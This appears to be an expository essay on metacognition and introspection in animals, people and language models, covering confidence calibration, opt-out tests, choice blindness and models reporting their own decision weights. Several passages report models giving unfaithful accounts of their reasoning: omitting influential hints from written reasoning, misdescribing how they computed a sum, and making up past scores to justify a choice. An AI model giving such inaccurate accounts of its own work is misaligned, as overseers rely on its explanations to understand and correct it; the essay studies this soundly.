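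The confidence a model expresses depends heavily on how researchers ask for it. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it described its confidence in words, 27% when it could decline to answer, and 80% when it gave a number. It tended to choose 5, the highest number on the scale, whatever the question. Someone who used only the numerical scale would conclude that the model hardly noticed uncertainty.

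*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced much of the overconfidence in the models it examined to a small group of internal components, which influenced the models' stated confidence but responded little to whether the answer was correct. Changing only ten of these components greatly improved calibration. Stronger changes seemed to disrupt other processes that carried useful information about confidence. Training on people's preferences may contribute to the overconfidence, since earlier studies found that it can make models more overconfident.

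Stated confidence can also depend on the character a model is playing. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) reports that a model gave lower confidence when told to answer as a layperson than when told to answer as an expert, regardless of how well it performed. Liu and colleagues report that telling models they had good metacognition made the uncertainty they expressed match their internal uncertainty more closely. The instruction gave them no new facts about the questions, so they must already have had some of the relevant information.

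### How much their confidence reveals

An overconfident model can still be sensitive if it is even more confident when it is right. Servajean and Servajean measured this in three models from 2025. Each model had to decide whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, or whether someone had removed the word "the" from it. The model then rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers used 20,000 trials for the first task and 10,000 for each of the others, far more than most studies of people. Their estimates of the M-ratio were:

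| Model | Positive or negative | Speech or writing | Missing "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Mistral-Medium-2508 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.69 |

All the scores were well above zero but below 1. The models' confidence carried much of the information that an ideal observer with the same d′ would have used. This is strong evidence that a model's confidence ratings aren't always empty phrases. But the balance would have scored higher than any of these models, so the results don't show that the models monitored their own thinking. Servajean and Servajean don't claim that they did.

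The study also shows why it is important to allow for task performance. A common measure of sensitivity, AUC2, is roughly the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. DeepSeek's AUC2 was 0.80 when it judged whether sentences were positive and only 0.57 when it looked for a missing "the". Its M-ratios, which allow for task performance, were almost the same on the two tasks, so the gap in AUC2 seems to reflect its much higher d′ on the first task (3.24 against 1.26) rather than better metacognition.

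The researchers then told the models that one of the two answers would be risky if wrong. The models usually gave that answer less readily, as a cautious person would, and GPT-5 adjusted its cutoff in the appropriate direction on every task. This control is useful, but a model could achieve it by requiring stronger evidence for the risky answer, without representing its own uncertainty. An engineer could similarly adjust a balance to tip left only when the left-hand bag was much heavier.

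Meta-d′ works best when there are two possible answers, whereas people often ask language models open questions. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) proposes a different score for such questions:

score = I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness)

H is how uncertain we are, before seeing the confidence rating, about whether an answer is correct. I is how much of that uncertainty the rating removes. Suppose a model gets half its answers right, and says "sure" after 80% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Its score is 0.28, meaning its confidence removes 28% of our uncertainty. If it always said "sure", the score would be zero. Among the models in the paper, the least accurate one had the most informative confidence, so a model can be better than others at judging its answers even if it is worse at answering questions.

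### Comparisons with people

Servajean and Servajean tested no people, and we can't fairly compare their models' scores with human scores from judging dots or gratings. Liu and colleagues describe studies that did compare models with people. On some tasks, such as predicting the results of American football games, leading commercial models were better than people at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. But these experiments often used fewer than 50 questions. Rahnev found that measures of metacognition are unreliable with so little data, so these studies are weak evidence that models have overtaken people.

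The same survey finds that models' sensitivity is generally weak to moderate and varies between tasks. Writing out a long chain of reasoning can make a model more accurate but worse at telling which of its answers are right. In one study, models were underconfident about coaching, although overconfidence was more common elsewhere.

People also seem to learn more from their performance than models do. Someone who expects to do well in a quiz and then struggles will usually lower their estimate of their score. Cash and colleagues found that people made such adjustments, but models had difficulty revising their confidence based on how they had just done. Barkan and colleagues found that leading models could predict better than chance whether they would succeed at a task, but their predictions didn't improve as they became more familiar with it.

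This difference is more revealing than overconfidence, because revising an estimate after unexpected failures requires a system to use evidence about how it has performed. Confidence can be informative without such evidence if the system follows a rule such as "be less sure about long questions". A model could still get the evidence by reading its earlier answers in the conversation, as an outsider could, so success wouldn't prove that it had looked inward. Failure wouldn't show that a model has no metacognition at all, since it might monitor individual answers without keeping track of its overall performance.

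### What a model's confidence represents

Researchers have begun to look for the source of models' confidence. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested models that can process images on simple visual tasks, such as judging which of two patches had the higher contrast. They measured the gap between the scores a model gave the two answers before it converted those scores into probabilities. The sign of the gap determines the answer, and its size shows how strongly the model favours that answer.

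Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba, gives the same scores every time it sees the same picture, so the researchers made many pictures of equal difficulty that differed in irrelevant details, such as the exact position of a patch. Among these pictures, Qwen was right more often when the gap between its scores was large. As the pictures became easier, the gap grew for correct answers and shrank for errors, as people's confidence does. The other models tested gave similar results on simple tasks, but the full pattern didn't appear in complex visual reasoning.

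These results show that the gap works like the evidence x in signal detection theory. It is also a clear case of a first-order signal, because it determines the model's answer and so can never disagree with it.

A model's stated confidence may involve something more. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied this mainly in Gemma 3 27B, a model made by Google, where they work. They asked it factual questions, then had it choose a phrase describing its confidence. Its ratings were moderately informative, since a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one about 71% of the time.

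The researchers found that the activations at the line break just after the answer contained information about confidence, before the model had processed the request for a rating. They replaced these activations with ones from another question. When the replacements came from a question on which the model had been unsure, its stated confidence fell, even though the original question and answer hadn't changed. Replacements from questions on which it had been equally confident had much less effect. So Gemma's stated confidence depends partly on an internal state that it computes before it processes the request for a rating.

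That state also predicted the model's stated confidence better than the probabilities of the words in its answer did alone. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well its answer fits the question, which they regard as a sophisticated kind of self-evaluation. This is some of the best evidence that a model's confidence can reflect more than how strongly it favoured an answer. But information other than a self-evaluation, such as how obscure the topic is, could also improve the prediction.

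It is also unclear how much the evaluation concerns the model itself. The researchers put Gemma's earlier answer back into the prompt before asking for its confidence. The network's activations depend only on the text it receives, so they would have been the same if a person had written that answer in the same place. Fleming and Daw would not see this as disqualifying, because their second-order observer judges its own choices much as it would judge someone else's. But that observer also accounts for how reliable its own choices usually are. To show that Gemma does this too, researchers would need to find that its confidence reflects its own record of mistakes, and not only how plausible the answer looks.

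## Tests without self-report in animals and language models

A language model has learned how people express confidence from a huge amount of human writing, so its confidence ratings are always subject to the gaming problem. One way to avoid this is to use a test in which fluent talk doesn't improve the score. Psychologists who study animals had to invent such tests because their subjects can't talk. They let an animal skip questions, then check whether it skips the ones it would have got wrong.

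J. David Smith and colleagues began this line of research in the 1990s. In one study, a dolphin pressed one paddle if a tone was at a fixed high pitch and another if it was lower. A third paddle let it skip the trial. The dolphin used the third paddle mostly for tones just below the fixed pitch, which it tended to confuse. Rhesus monkeys behaved similarly when judging whether dots filled a box densely or sparsely.

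But the dolphin could hear the tone when it chose. It might have learned that tones just below the fixed pitch seldom led to a reward, and pressed the third paddle whenever it heard one. It would then have learned about tones rather than about its own uncertainty.

### Hampton's memory test

Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, tested two monkeys on their memory, so they had to judge something no longer in front of them. Crystal and Foote (2009), in *Metacognition in Animals*, describe the procedure. A monkey saw a picture on a touchscreen and then waited, sometimes for more than three minutes. On two-thirds of the trials, it could then take a memory test or decline it. On the other third, it had to take the test.

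In the test, the monkey had to pick the picture it had seen from a group. A correct answer earned a peanut and a wrong one earned nothing. Declining the test always earned a food pellet, which monkeys like less than peanuts. A monkey that could tell when it had forgotten the picture would do best to take the pellet on those trials.

The clearest results came from a monkey that declined tests more often after longer delays. It was also more accurate on tests it had chosen than on tests it had to take, especially when the delay was long. The monkey could have learned a rule such as "decline after a long wait", but if it had used only that rule, it should have been equally accurate on chosen and required tests after the same 100-second delay. The difference suggests that its choice depended on something that varied between trials with equal delays, such as how well it remembered the picture.

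Before the pictures appeared, Hampton's monkeys had to decide whether to decline the test. This timing is also important, because if the option to decline had appeared beside the pictures, a monkey might have chosen it just because no picture attracted it strongly. Hampton (2019) argues that an animal choosing before it sees the pictures has little except its memory to go on.

Some animals that succeed with the easier timing fail when they must decide before the test. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) describes experiments in which orangutans and gorillas could look for two grapes under one of several cups or take a single grape from a safe cup. They tended to take the single grape when they lacked the information to find the two. But when they had to decide before the memory test, only one animal in each experiment avoided the trials it was likely to fail.

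### Opting out without self-knowledge

In 2008 the philosopher Peter Carruthers argued that first-order states could explain all of these results. Beliefs and desires vary in strength, and an animal can act on a weak belief without representing it as weak. Suppose the peanut for passing the test is worth 2 to a monkey, and the pellet for skipping it is worth 1. If the monkey believes with strength 0.4 that it saw a rabbit, taking the test is worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so the monkey chooses the pellet. This choice requires a belief about a picture and desires for food, but no belief about the monkey's own memory.

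The two-pan balance from the discussion of confidence could pass a similar test. If an engineer made it ring a bell whenever the tilt was slight, and the bell counted as declining to answer, the balance would decline the hardest comparisons and be more accurate on the rest.

Some animals also look for more information when they are unsure. To explain this, Carruthers proposed a gatekeeping mechanism that stops an animal from acting when two competing plans are almost equally strong and makes it look for more information. Critics replied that a mechanism that assesses whether first-order processes are ready to produce an answer counts as metacognition. The critics have a good case if metacognition means a feedback loop that regulates thinking, but not if, as Carruthers uses the term, it requires the animal to represent its belief as a belief.

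Carruthers is also cautious about the human evidence. People who skip a trial in these experiments usually say they felt uncertain, but he doubts this shows that a judgement about their own minds caused the choice.

In 2008, Smith and colleagues, who had done much to establish the case for animal metacognition, modelled the rival explanation mathematically. In their model, each possible response has a strength, and the animal makes the strongest one. The strength of a response to the task falls as the stimulus becomes harder to classify. The decline response has a low, constant strength because it has earned rewards in the past. Crystal and Foote apply the same model to Hampton's monkeys by assuming that the memory of the picture fades during the delay.

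Suppose, for illustration, that a monkey answers correctly 90% of the time when its memory is strong and 25% when it is weak. It declines whenever its memory is weak, because the decline response is then the strongest. After a short delay, 5% of its memories are weak, and after a long delay, half are:

| | Tests declined | Accuracy when it chooses the test | Accuracy when it must take the test |
|---|---|---|---|
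| Short delay | 5% | 90% | 87% |
| Long delay | 50% | 90% | 58% |

This imaginary monkey declines more tests after a long delay, and its advantage on chosen tests grows from 3 to 32 percentage points. Researchers had treated these two results as the standard for metacognition since 1999, but the calculation includes nothing that represents the monkey's own memory.

Crystal and Foote accepted that the model also explained their own results. In 2007 they had reported that rats could decline a test of whether a noise was short or long. A correct answer earned six pellets, a wrong one earned none, and declining earned three. The rats declined difficult tests more often and did worse on difficult tests when they couldn't decline. With two possible answers, a guess would earn three pellets on average, the same as declining. A rat that declined might therefore have preferred a certain reward to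 a gamble. This fits Carruthers and Williams's later proposal that animals in these experiments assess risk rather than their own knowledge.

### Attempts to rule out simpler explanations

Researchers have since tried to remove the cues and rewards that an animal could learn to use. One method is to change the task. An animal that has learned to decline a test after a particular cue should struggle when that cue is missing, but one that monitors its memory should adapt. Templer and Hampton (2011) made several such changes in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*. According to Subias and colleagues, monkeys in this and other studies tended to decline when the experimenters had not shown them a picture to remember.

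Smith and colleagues delayed feedback, giving monkeys all their rewards and penalties for several trials together, which made it harder for them to learn which response had earned which result. Washburn and colleagues instead disrupted a monkey's memory with magnetic pulses, and it still declined tests appropriately. Nothing the monkey could see on the screen easily explains this result, but the study tested only one monkey.

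Comparing species helps answer the objection that animals treat "uncertain" as just a third category, like "medium" between "small" and "large". Beran and colleagues taught capuchin monkeys to classify boxes of dots as sparse, intermediate or dense, and the monkeys used the intermediate response well. When the experimenters replaced that response with an option to skip the trial, the capuchins rarely skipped, even though wrong answers brought penalties. Macaques do use such an option, so they are probably not treating it as another category. The capuchins' reluctance to skip doesn't show that they lack metacognition, because they seem unusually willing to take risks.

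Subias and colleagues report a consensus that simple associative learning cannot fully explain what monkeys and apes do in these tests. Crystal and Foote's assessment in 2009 was less favourable, and later experiments have ruled out many explanations based on particular cues. They don't rule out the explanation that a weak memory directly makes an animal less willing to take the test. A weak memory would have the same effect in a new task, with delayed feedback, or after a magnetic pulse. The psychologist Josef Perner describes the remaining problem as telling whether an animal is merely uncertain or knows that it is uncertain.

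Crystal and Foote resolve such cases with Morgan's canon, the rule that psychologists should not credit an animal with a complex process when a simpler one would explain its behaviour. Under this rule, anyone who proposes the complex process has to provide more evidence, but the rule itself isn't evidence about which process the animal used. Subias and colleagues point out that people may rely on external cues when they judge their own knowledge, so finding that an animal uses such cues doesn't rule out metacognition.

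### Why researchers turned to the brain

If a weak memory and a judgement that the memory is weak lead to the same choice, researchers can look for a difference inside the animal. In 2008 Adam Kepecs and colleagues recorded nerve cells in rats that had to decide which of two odours was stronger in a mixture. After choosing, the rats waited for a possible reward. Before they learned the result, some cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, fired at different rates after right and wrong choices about the same mixture. In a further test, the rats could give up waiting and start again, and their willingness to wait varied with how likely they were to be right.

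The recordings showed that the rats' brains contained information about how reliable a choice was, as well as which choice the rat had made. They did not show that this information came from a second-order process. As the task got easier, the cells' activity changed in the same way as people's confidence does, but a first-order model also predicts that pattern.

Experiments that interfere with the brain come closer to separating the two. Subias and colleagues describe work by Miyamoto and colleagues, who temporarily inactivated parts of the frontal cortex in monkeys. The monkeys became worse at judging their memories but remembered as well as before. This would be surprising if a weak memory directly controlled the judgement. Giving monkeys a simultaneous second task can also impair their judgements of uncertainty without making them less accurate on the main task.

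The results support a partly separate process for judging memory. But inactivating a region, like the human brain damage discussed earlier, could simply add noise between the memory and the choice. A study by Cai and colleagues makes noise less likely to be the whole explanation. When they disrupted part of the prefrontal cortex, monkeys began to use their own response times as a cue to whether they were right. The disruption therefore seems to have changed what the monkeys based their judgements on, as well as their accuracy.

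### A language model with a teammate

Ackerman (2025) adapted the opt-out design to language models in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*. In the Delegate Game, a model either answers each question or passes it to an imaginary teammate, with the aim of getting as many right answers as possible for the team. The model sees a record of the teammate's results on 50 earlier questions. In Ackerman's example, the record also includes the model's own earlier answers but doesn't show whether they were right.

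The model should answer when it is more likely than its teammate to be right. Suppose it has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 10% chance on the other half, while the teammate has a 50% chance on every question. Answering everything gives a score of 50%, and so does delegating everything. If the model can tell the two kinds of question apart, it can answer the first kind and delegate the second, for a score of 70%.

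Ackerman used 447 difficult science questions and 500 questions about obscure facts, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. The models first answered the questions outside the game, so Ackerman could check whether they were more likely to delegate the questions they tended to get wrong.

A model could do this without consulting its own knowledge, by delegating questions that look hard to anyone. Ackerman therefore controlled for features such as topic, length and the proportion of characters that weren't letters. For the science questions, Ackerman also controlled for people's difficulty ratings. Where possible, Ackerman also asked the model what percentage of college-educated people would answer correctly. These controls have the same purpose as comparing a monkey's chosen and forced tests after equal delays.

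The main measure was the partial correlation between a model's earlier accuracy and its choice to answer, which is the correlation left after removing what the control variables explain. Many models had a statistically significant correlation, but the highest value across 17 models and four sets of questions was 0.3. Earlier accuracy therefore explained at most about 9% (0.3 squared) of the variation in choices that the control variables left unexplained.

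Earlier accuracy is an imperfect measure of uncertainty because a model can guess correctly or be confidently wrong. For models that reveal their token probabilities, Ackerman also used entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability the model gave to each possible answer when it first saw the question. Four equally likely answers give an entropy of 2 bits. If one answer has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, the entropy is 0.24 bits. Most of these models delegated more often when this entropy was higher, and the strongest partial correlation was almost 0.5.

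The network produces the probabilities at the end of its calculation, so the model can't use them to choose whether to delegate. Ackerman suggests that it may instead use an earlier internal signal related to them.

### How well the models used what they knew

The models often relied on poor clues. Almost 30% of the question features that significantly predicted delegation predicted it in the wrong direction. For example, several models delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they did better than average on them. Some also seemed reluctant to delegate, even to a teammate that had got every earlier question right. OpenAI's models had a particularly consistent bias towards answering questions themselves, which Ackerman attributes partly to their training.

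Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, achieved a team score higher than both its own score and its teammate's. Its gains were 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. The other models may have had some information about their own accuracy, but they didn't use it well enough to benefit.

The models' explanations show why tests without self-report are useful. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes gave reasons for its choices unprompted. One reply put its score on the earlier 50 questions at 11 correct, and others put it at 32. It seemed to make up these scores, sometimes to suit the choice it was about to make. Ackerman also asked models directly how likely they were to answer correctly. Compared with their choices in the game, these ratings depended more on how hard the questions looked and, in most cases, less on the models' original uncertainty.

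In the game, a model that can either answer or delegate might delegate only because its tendency towards every possible answer is weak. Hampton avoided a similar problem by offering the choice before the pictures. Ackerman therefore tested some of the more successful models on a version in which they first had to say only whether they would answer. They generally still delegated more when their original uncertainty was higher, but the effect was smaller. Competition between responses may explain part of the original result, though Ackerman notes that the awkward instructions might also have confused the models.

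Ackerman's controls cover how difficult a question looks and how hard it is likely to be for people, but not how often other language models get it wrong. Models trained on similar text may share weaknesses that people don't have. A model's choices could therefore come from having learned to recognise questions that language models often get wrong, without detecting anything about its own state. Researchers could test this by adding other models' accuracy to the controls and checking whether each model's own uncertainty still predicts its choices.

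### Changing an answer it cannot see

Ackerman used the Second Chance Game to test whether language models know what answer they would give to a question, which is different from knowing that they can answer it. A model sees a question it has answered before and is told that its answer was wrong, but isn't shown that answer. To succeed, the model needs to work out what it would have said and choose something else.

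Models sometimes change their answers just because the wording around a question has changed. Ackerman measured this with a neutral message saying that the earlier response had been lost, then calculated

score = (change rate in the game − neutral change rate) / (1 − neutral change rate)

If a model changes 20% of its answers after the neutral message and 60% in the game, its score is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. Many models scored above zero, but even the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

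Some models could have changed their answers by adding randomness or choosing implausible options. Ackerman therefore checked whether a model tended to switch to its original second choice, and whether it became less certain overall. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the only models whose results on both multiple-choice sets didn't fit any of the simpler strategies tested. They were not the best at the Delegate Game, so the two abilities may be partly separate.

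Ackerman concludes that the models had limited metacognition that depended on context and seemed different in kind from human metacognition. Liu and colleagues contrast this with other studies, which found that models were far from able to give informative confidence judgements. The models Ackerman tested came out between early 2024 and August 2025, and newer ones mostly did better in the Delegate Game. The size of the effects is therefore a poor guide to what the leading models of 2026 can do.

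### What opting out shows in monkeys and models

Monkeys can't be imitating descriptions of uncertainty, because they have never read any, but they have had many trials in which to learn what earns food. A language model in Ackerman's game gets no reward for each choice and has little chance to learn from its own results, but it starts with a lot of information about which questions people find hard. The main concern is therefore that monkeys may rely on learned associations and models on clues in the question.

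Successful opting out by the monkeys or the models is good evidence that their choices depend on something related to their chance of being right. For Hampton's monkeys, the best candidate is memory strength. For the models, it is probably an internal signal of uncertainty, though the possibility of shared weaknesses makes this less certain. Whether using such a signal counts as metacognition depends on the definition, as it did with Carruthers's gatekeeping mechanism.

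Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, draw the same parallel with the animal debate. They set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The model must have privileged access, meaning its report depends on information about its own states that isn't available from the input. The report must also come from a second-order process. They point out that a model also uses its internal states when it classifies a film review as positive, but nobody would call that introspection.

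Singh and colleagues argue that behaviour alone can't establish the second condition, and that progress in animal research required evidence from both behaviour and the brain. Researchers could look for similar evidence in language models by disabling parts of a network while it plays the Delegate Game. If disabling one part made the model worse at choosing which questions to delegate but no worse at answering them, the result would resemble the one from monkeys whose judgements failed while their memories stayed intact. Researchers would then need to check what that part represents, since it might only pass on how strongly the model favours an answer.

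## How well people and language models explain and predict their own choices

A chess player can be sure that a move is good without knowing what made her think of it. Hampton's and Ackerman's opt-out tests measure whether a subject can tell how likely its answer is to be right. Explaining a choice takes a different kind of self-knowledge, and psychologists have long disagreed about how much of it people have.

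In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the best-known case that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. They thought people mostly guess when explaining what they did, using the common-sense theories they would use to explain somebody else's behaviour.

In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when the experimenters asked for reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it could have had an effect when asked about it directly.

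A shopper who said that her pair was better made was wrong about the stockings, but she may have been right about her reason for choosing them. She may have compared the fabrics, as she said, but done so from left to right and favoured whichever pair she looked at last. Position would then have affected the comparison without being one of her reasons. So the experiment is strong evidence that people can miss an influence on their choices, but weaker evidence that they don't know what they were trying to do.

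In other studies, Nisbett and Wilson asked outsiders to predict what would influence people's judgements. The outsiders' predictions closely resembled the participants' explanations of their own judgements. If the participants had been using private information, their explanations should have differed from the outsiders' predictions and been more accurate.

### Explaining a choice you didn't make

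In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. On a few trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead. People noticed the swap at the time in only about 13% of these trials. Including cases where people later said they had suspected something raised the figure to no more than about 26%.

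Most people then explained why they had preferred a face they had just rejected. Some mentioned a detail, such as earrings, that only the substituted face had. The explanations were about as detailed, emotional and confident as the ones people gave for their real choices. The researchers called the effect choice blindness. They later repeated the experiment with supermarket shoppers who tasted two jams or smelled two teas, and the shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps.

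These people had good reason to trust the experimenter, so the results don't show that people invent explanations when nobody is tricking them. But the results do make a fluent and sincere explanation weaker evidence. If people explain false choices as readily as real ones, having a ready explanation hardly affects the odds that it is true.

### Interpreting ourselves

Peter Carruthers, who argued that first-order states could explain why animals opt out, proposed in 2011 that people use the same mental faculty to understand themselves and others. In his theory of self-knowledge, this faculty has direct access only to sensory information, which includes mental images and inner speech as well as sights and sounds. People therefore have to infer their own beliefs and decisions from that information.

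According to Carruthers, a woman who hears the words "I'll ring Mum tonight" in her head interprets them as a decision, much as she would if a friend had said them aloud. She doesn't notice herself interpreting them, because the process is fast and relies on the assumption that people know their own minds directly. When the evidence is misleading, as it was for the people holding the wrong photograph, she will reach a false conclusion and feel that she simply knows it.

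The theory allows that we can know ourselves better than strangers do. The woman has overheard her own inner speech and been present at everything she has done, so she has far more evidence about herself than anyone else has. Because the theory can explain both a person's mistakes about themselves and their advantage over an observer, it is hard to test by accuracy alone.

### When people do know how they chose

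Five studies published in 2025 gave people a better chance to show what they knew. In one, reported in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues asked people to make 100 choices, each between two homes to rent. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as its size, kitchen and the traffic nearby. Afterwards, people rated how much each attribute had mattered to them and said whether they had used any of three shortcuts. In another study, people chose between real films and had to watch the trailer of one they had picked.

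To check these reports, the researchers needed an independent estimate of how each person had chosen. They started from a standard model in which the value of a home is

value = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₉a₉

Each a is the home's score on one attribute, and each w is the weight the person gives that attribute. Suppose someone cares only about size, with a weight of 0.7, and quiet, with a weight of 0.3. A home that scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for quiet has a value of 0.69. One that scores 0.4 for size and 1.0 for quiet has a value of 0.58, so the person should prefer the first. From 100 choices, the researchers could find the weights that best predicted what the person chose.

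Some people take shortcuts when they choose. They decide by a single attribute, weight everything they care about equally, or look only at which home is better on each attribute and ignore by how much. The researchers also fitted models of these shortcuts and found that only 40% of people used the full calculation. Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone used it, so they may have marked some accurate reports as wrong.

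In the two studies of homes, the average correlation between the weights people reported and the weights in their choices was 0.80 and 0.86. In the film study it was 0.57. About half the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, so they could get a perfect correlation of 1 just by naming it. Excluding these people, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. People described their method less accurately. Between 35% and 47% identified the right combination of shortcuts, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

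Morris and colleagues described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, who predicted a much lower correlation for the weights, 0.44 on average. Only three predicted 0.80 or higher.

The researchers also repeated Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders. They showed each observer all the choices one person had made and paid the observer for accurately estimating that person's weights. The observers' average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below those of the people who had made the choices. Observers can learn a lot from choices alone, so people's accuracy about themselves could come partly from watching what they do. The gap suggests that the people who made the choices also had information the observers lacked.

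That information might not have come from introspection. Someone who has known for years that she hates small homes could report this without noticing anything about how she made these 100 choices. But if people relied on such knowledge, those with more experience of choosing homes or films should have been more accurate, and they weren't. Observers who resembled the chooser in traits such as age and background also did no better than other observers. Morris and colleagues think these results make it unlikely that self-knowledge from outside the task explains the whole gap, though they don't rule it out.

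The task also made self-knowledge easier. The attributes appeared in a table, and the researchers told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. People rarely have either advantage when they make real decisions. Other studies, in which people chose between imaginary schools, found average correlations of only 0.34 to 0.54.

The shoppers choosing stockings had a harder task than the people Morris and colleagues studied, because they did not think they were choosing by position. Morris and colleagues listed considerations that people had already been looking at and asked how much each had mattered. People can be good at this and still be bad at identifying an influence they had not considered. To connect the two tasks, Morris and colleagues suggest using subtle visual cues that are known to change how people weigh attributes, then asking people what changed. If people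 could report an effect they had no reason to expect, common sense would be a poor explanation of their success.

### Mistaken explanations by language models

Language models can also explain their choices in ways that don't match what they did. When researchers at Anthropic asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it said that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. School textbooks teach people to add this way, but Claude had used an estimate of the total, which its reply left out. Nisbett and Wilson would have expected a person to give a similar kind of explanation.

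In 2023 Turpin and colleagues ran an experiment that closely resembled the stockings experiment. They gave models a series of example questions, arranged so that the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong. They wrote plausible reasons for their answers but almost never mentioned the pattern.

Models can make this mistake even when they write out their reasoning before answering. In 2025, a team at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was C. If a model changed its answer to the one in the hint, the hint had probably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

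The written reasoning is therefore an incomplete record of what determines a model's answer. The models may still have had information about the hint's effect and left it out because they were solving a problem and nobody had asked what influenced them. Similarly, a person who works through a sum on paper doesn't usually write down that she glanced at her neighbour's answer, though she may well know that she did. Researchers have to ask a model what influenced its answer to find out what it can report.

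### Asking models for their weights

In 2025, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues adapted the study of choices for language models. They trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth might be choosing a flat, for example, and another character a holiday. The researchers gave each character random weights for five attributes, so floor space might matter 2.3 times as much as natural light. During training, the models saw only pairs of options and which one the character preferred, not the weights.

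In a new conversation, the researchers then asked the models how much weight each attribute had. The weights the models reported had a correlation of about 0.5 with the weights in their choices. The models couldn't have got this result by common sense, since the weights were random. They also couldn't have worked out the weights by looking at their choices, because the new conversation didn't contain any.

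The researchers next trained the models on examples of accurate reports for half of the characters. For the other half, the correlation rose to about 0.75. This is close to the human results for homes, although the tasks differed too much for a direct comparison. The training also improved the models' reports about new characters, for whom they had not been taught any weights. For these characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model.

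Plunkett and colleagues don't claim to have shown introspection. Training a model to choose by certain weights might also have stored a description of those weights, which the model could later report without examining how it chooses. Similarly, a man who learned from an eye test that he confuses red and green can report this accurately without looking at anything.

The Alignment Forum post *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* calls this problem causal bypassing. The experimenter's intervention creates an inner process and also produces an accurate report of it by a route that doesn't involve the process, so the two agree because they have a common cause. The same problem affects an earlier finding by Betley and colleagues that models trained to write insecure code said their code was insecure.

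The experiment with new characters partly addresses this objection, because training had not given the models those weights and so could not have stored a description of them at the same time. But those weights probably followed common sense. Most people prefer a larger flat, and a model could choose and report accordingly without knowing anything about its own choices. Random weights avoid this problem, but training could have stored a description of them, so neither experiment rules out both explanations. A better test would change how a model chooses without retraining it, for instance by altering its activations so that floor space matters less. If the reported weight also fell, the report would depend on how the model chooses.

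Other evidence suggests that newer models are better at this. In *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) developed a similar method for testing people. *Worth the Weight* describes two studies that used it to compare language models with 436 people. Both chose between homes with six attributes, then stated how much each attribute had mattered. GPT-4o's reports matched its choices significantly less well than people's matched theirs. The reports of three later models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were at least as accurate as people's.

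GPT-4o's poor result doesn't conflict with its success in Plunkett and colleagues' experiment, because they had trained it and used a different task. Later models did better, which is a good reason not to judge current ones by GPT-4o. But accuracy alone doesn't show how a model produced its report. Morris and colleagues' observers did fairly well by studying somebody else's choices, and a model that can reread its own choices could do the same. It could also state the weights most people would give and then choose as most people would. To rule out these explanations, researchers need to compare the model with an observer.

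### Can a model predict itself better than another model can?

In 2024 Binder and colleagues used a second language model as the observer. They asked a model to predict its own behaviour in imaginary situations, such as the second character of its answer to a certain question. They had trained both models on the same examples of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second did, and continued to do so after further training had changed its behaviour. The researchers concluded that the first model had privileged access, since the two should have done equally well if the examples contained all the useful information. They found this advantage only on simple tasks.

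A model could succeed in this experiment simply by working out its answer internally and then picking out the second character. Similarly, if someone asks which letter your answer to "What is the capital of France?" would begin with, you think of Paris and say "P". You have used your own memory, which nobody else can do for you, but you haven't examined it. The model would have privileged access to its answer, which is the first of Singh and colleagues' conditions for introspection, but it would not meet the second, because it would not need to represent anything about its own states.

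Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raised a different objection. A model might predict itself better than it predicts other models only because it resembles itself more than it resembles them. Similarly, a man who assumes that everyone likes what he likes will predict his own order in a restaurant better than a stranger's. If he has a twin with the same tastes, he will predict his twin's order almost as well as his own.

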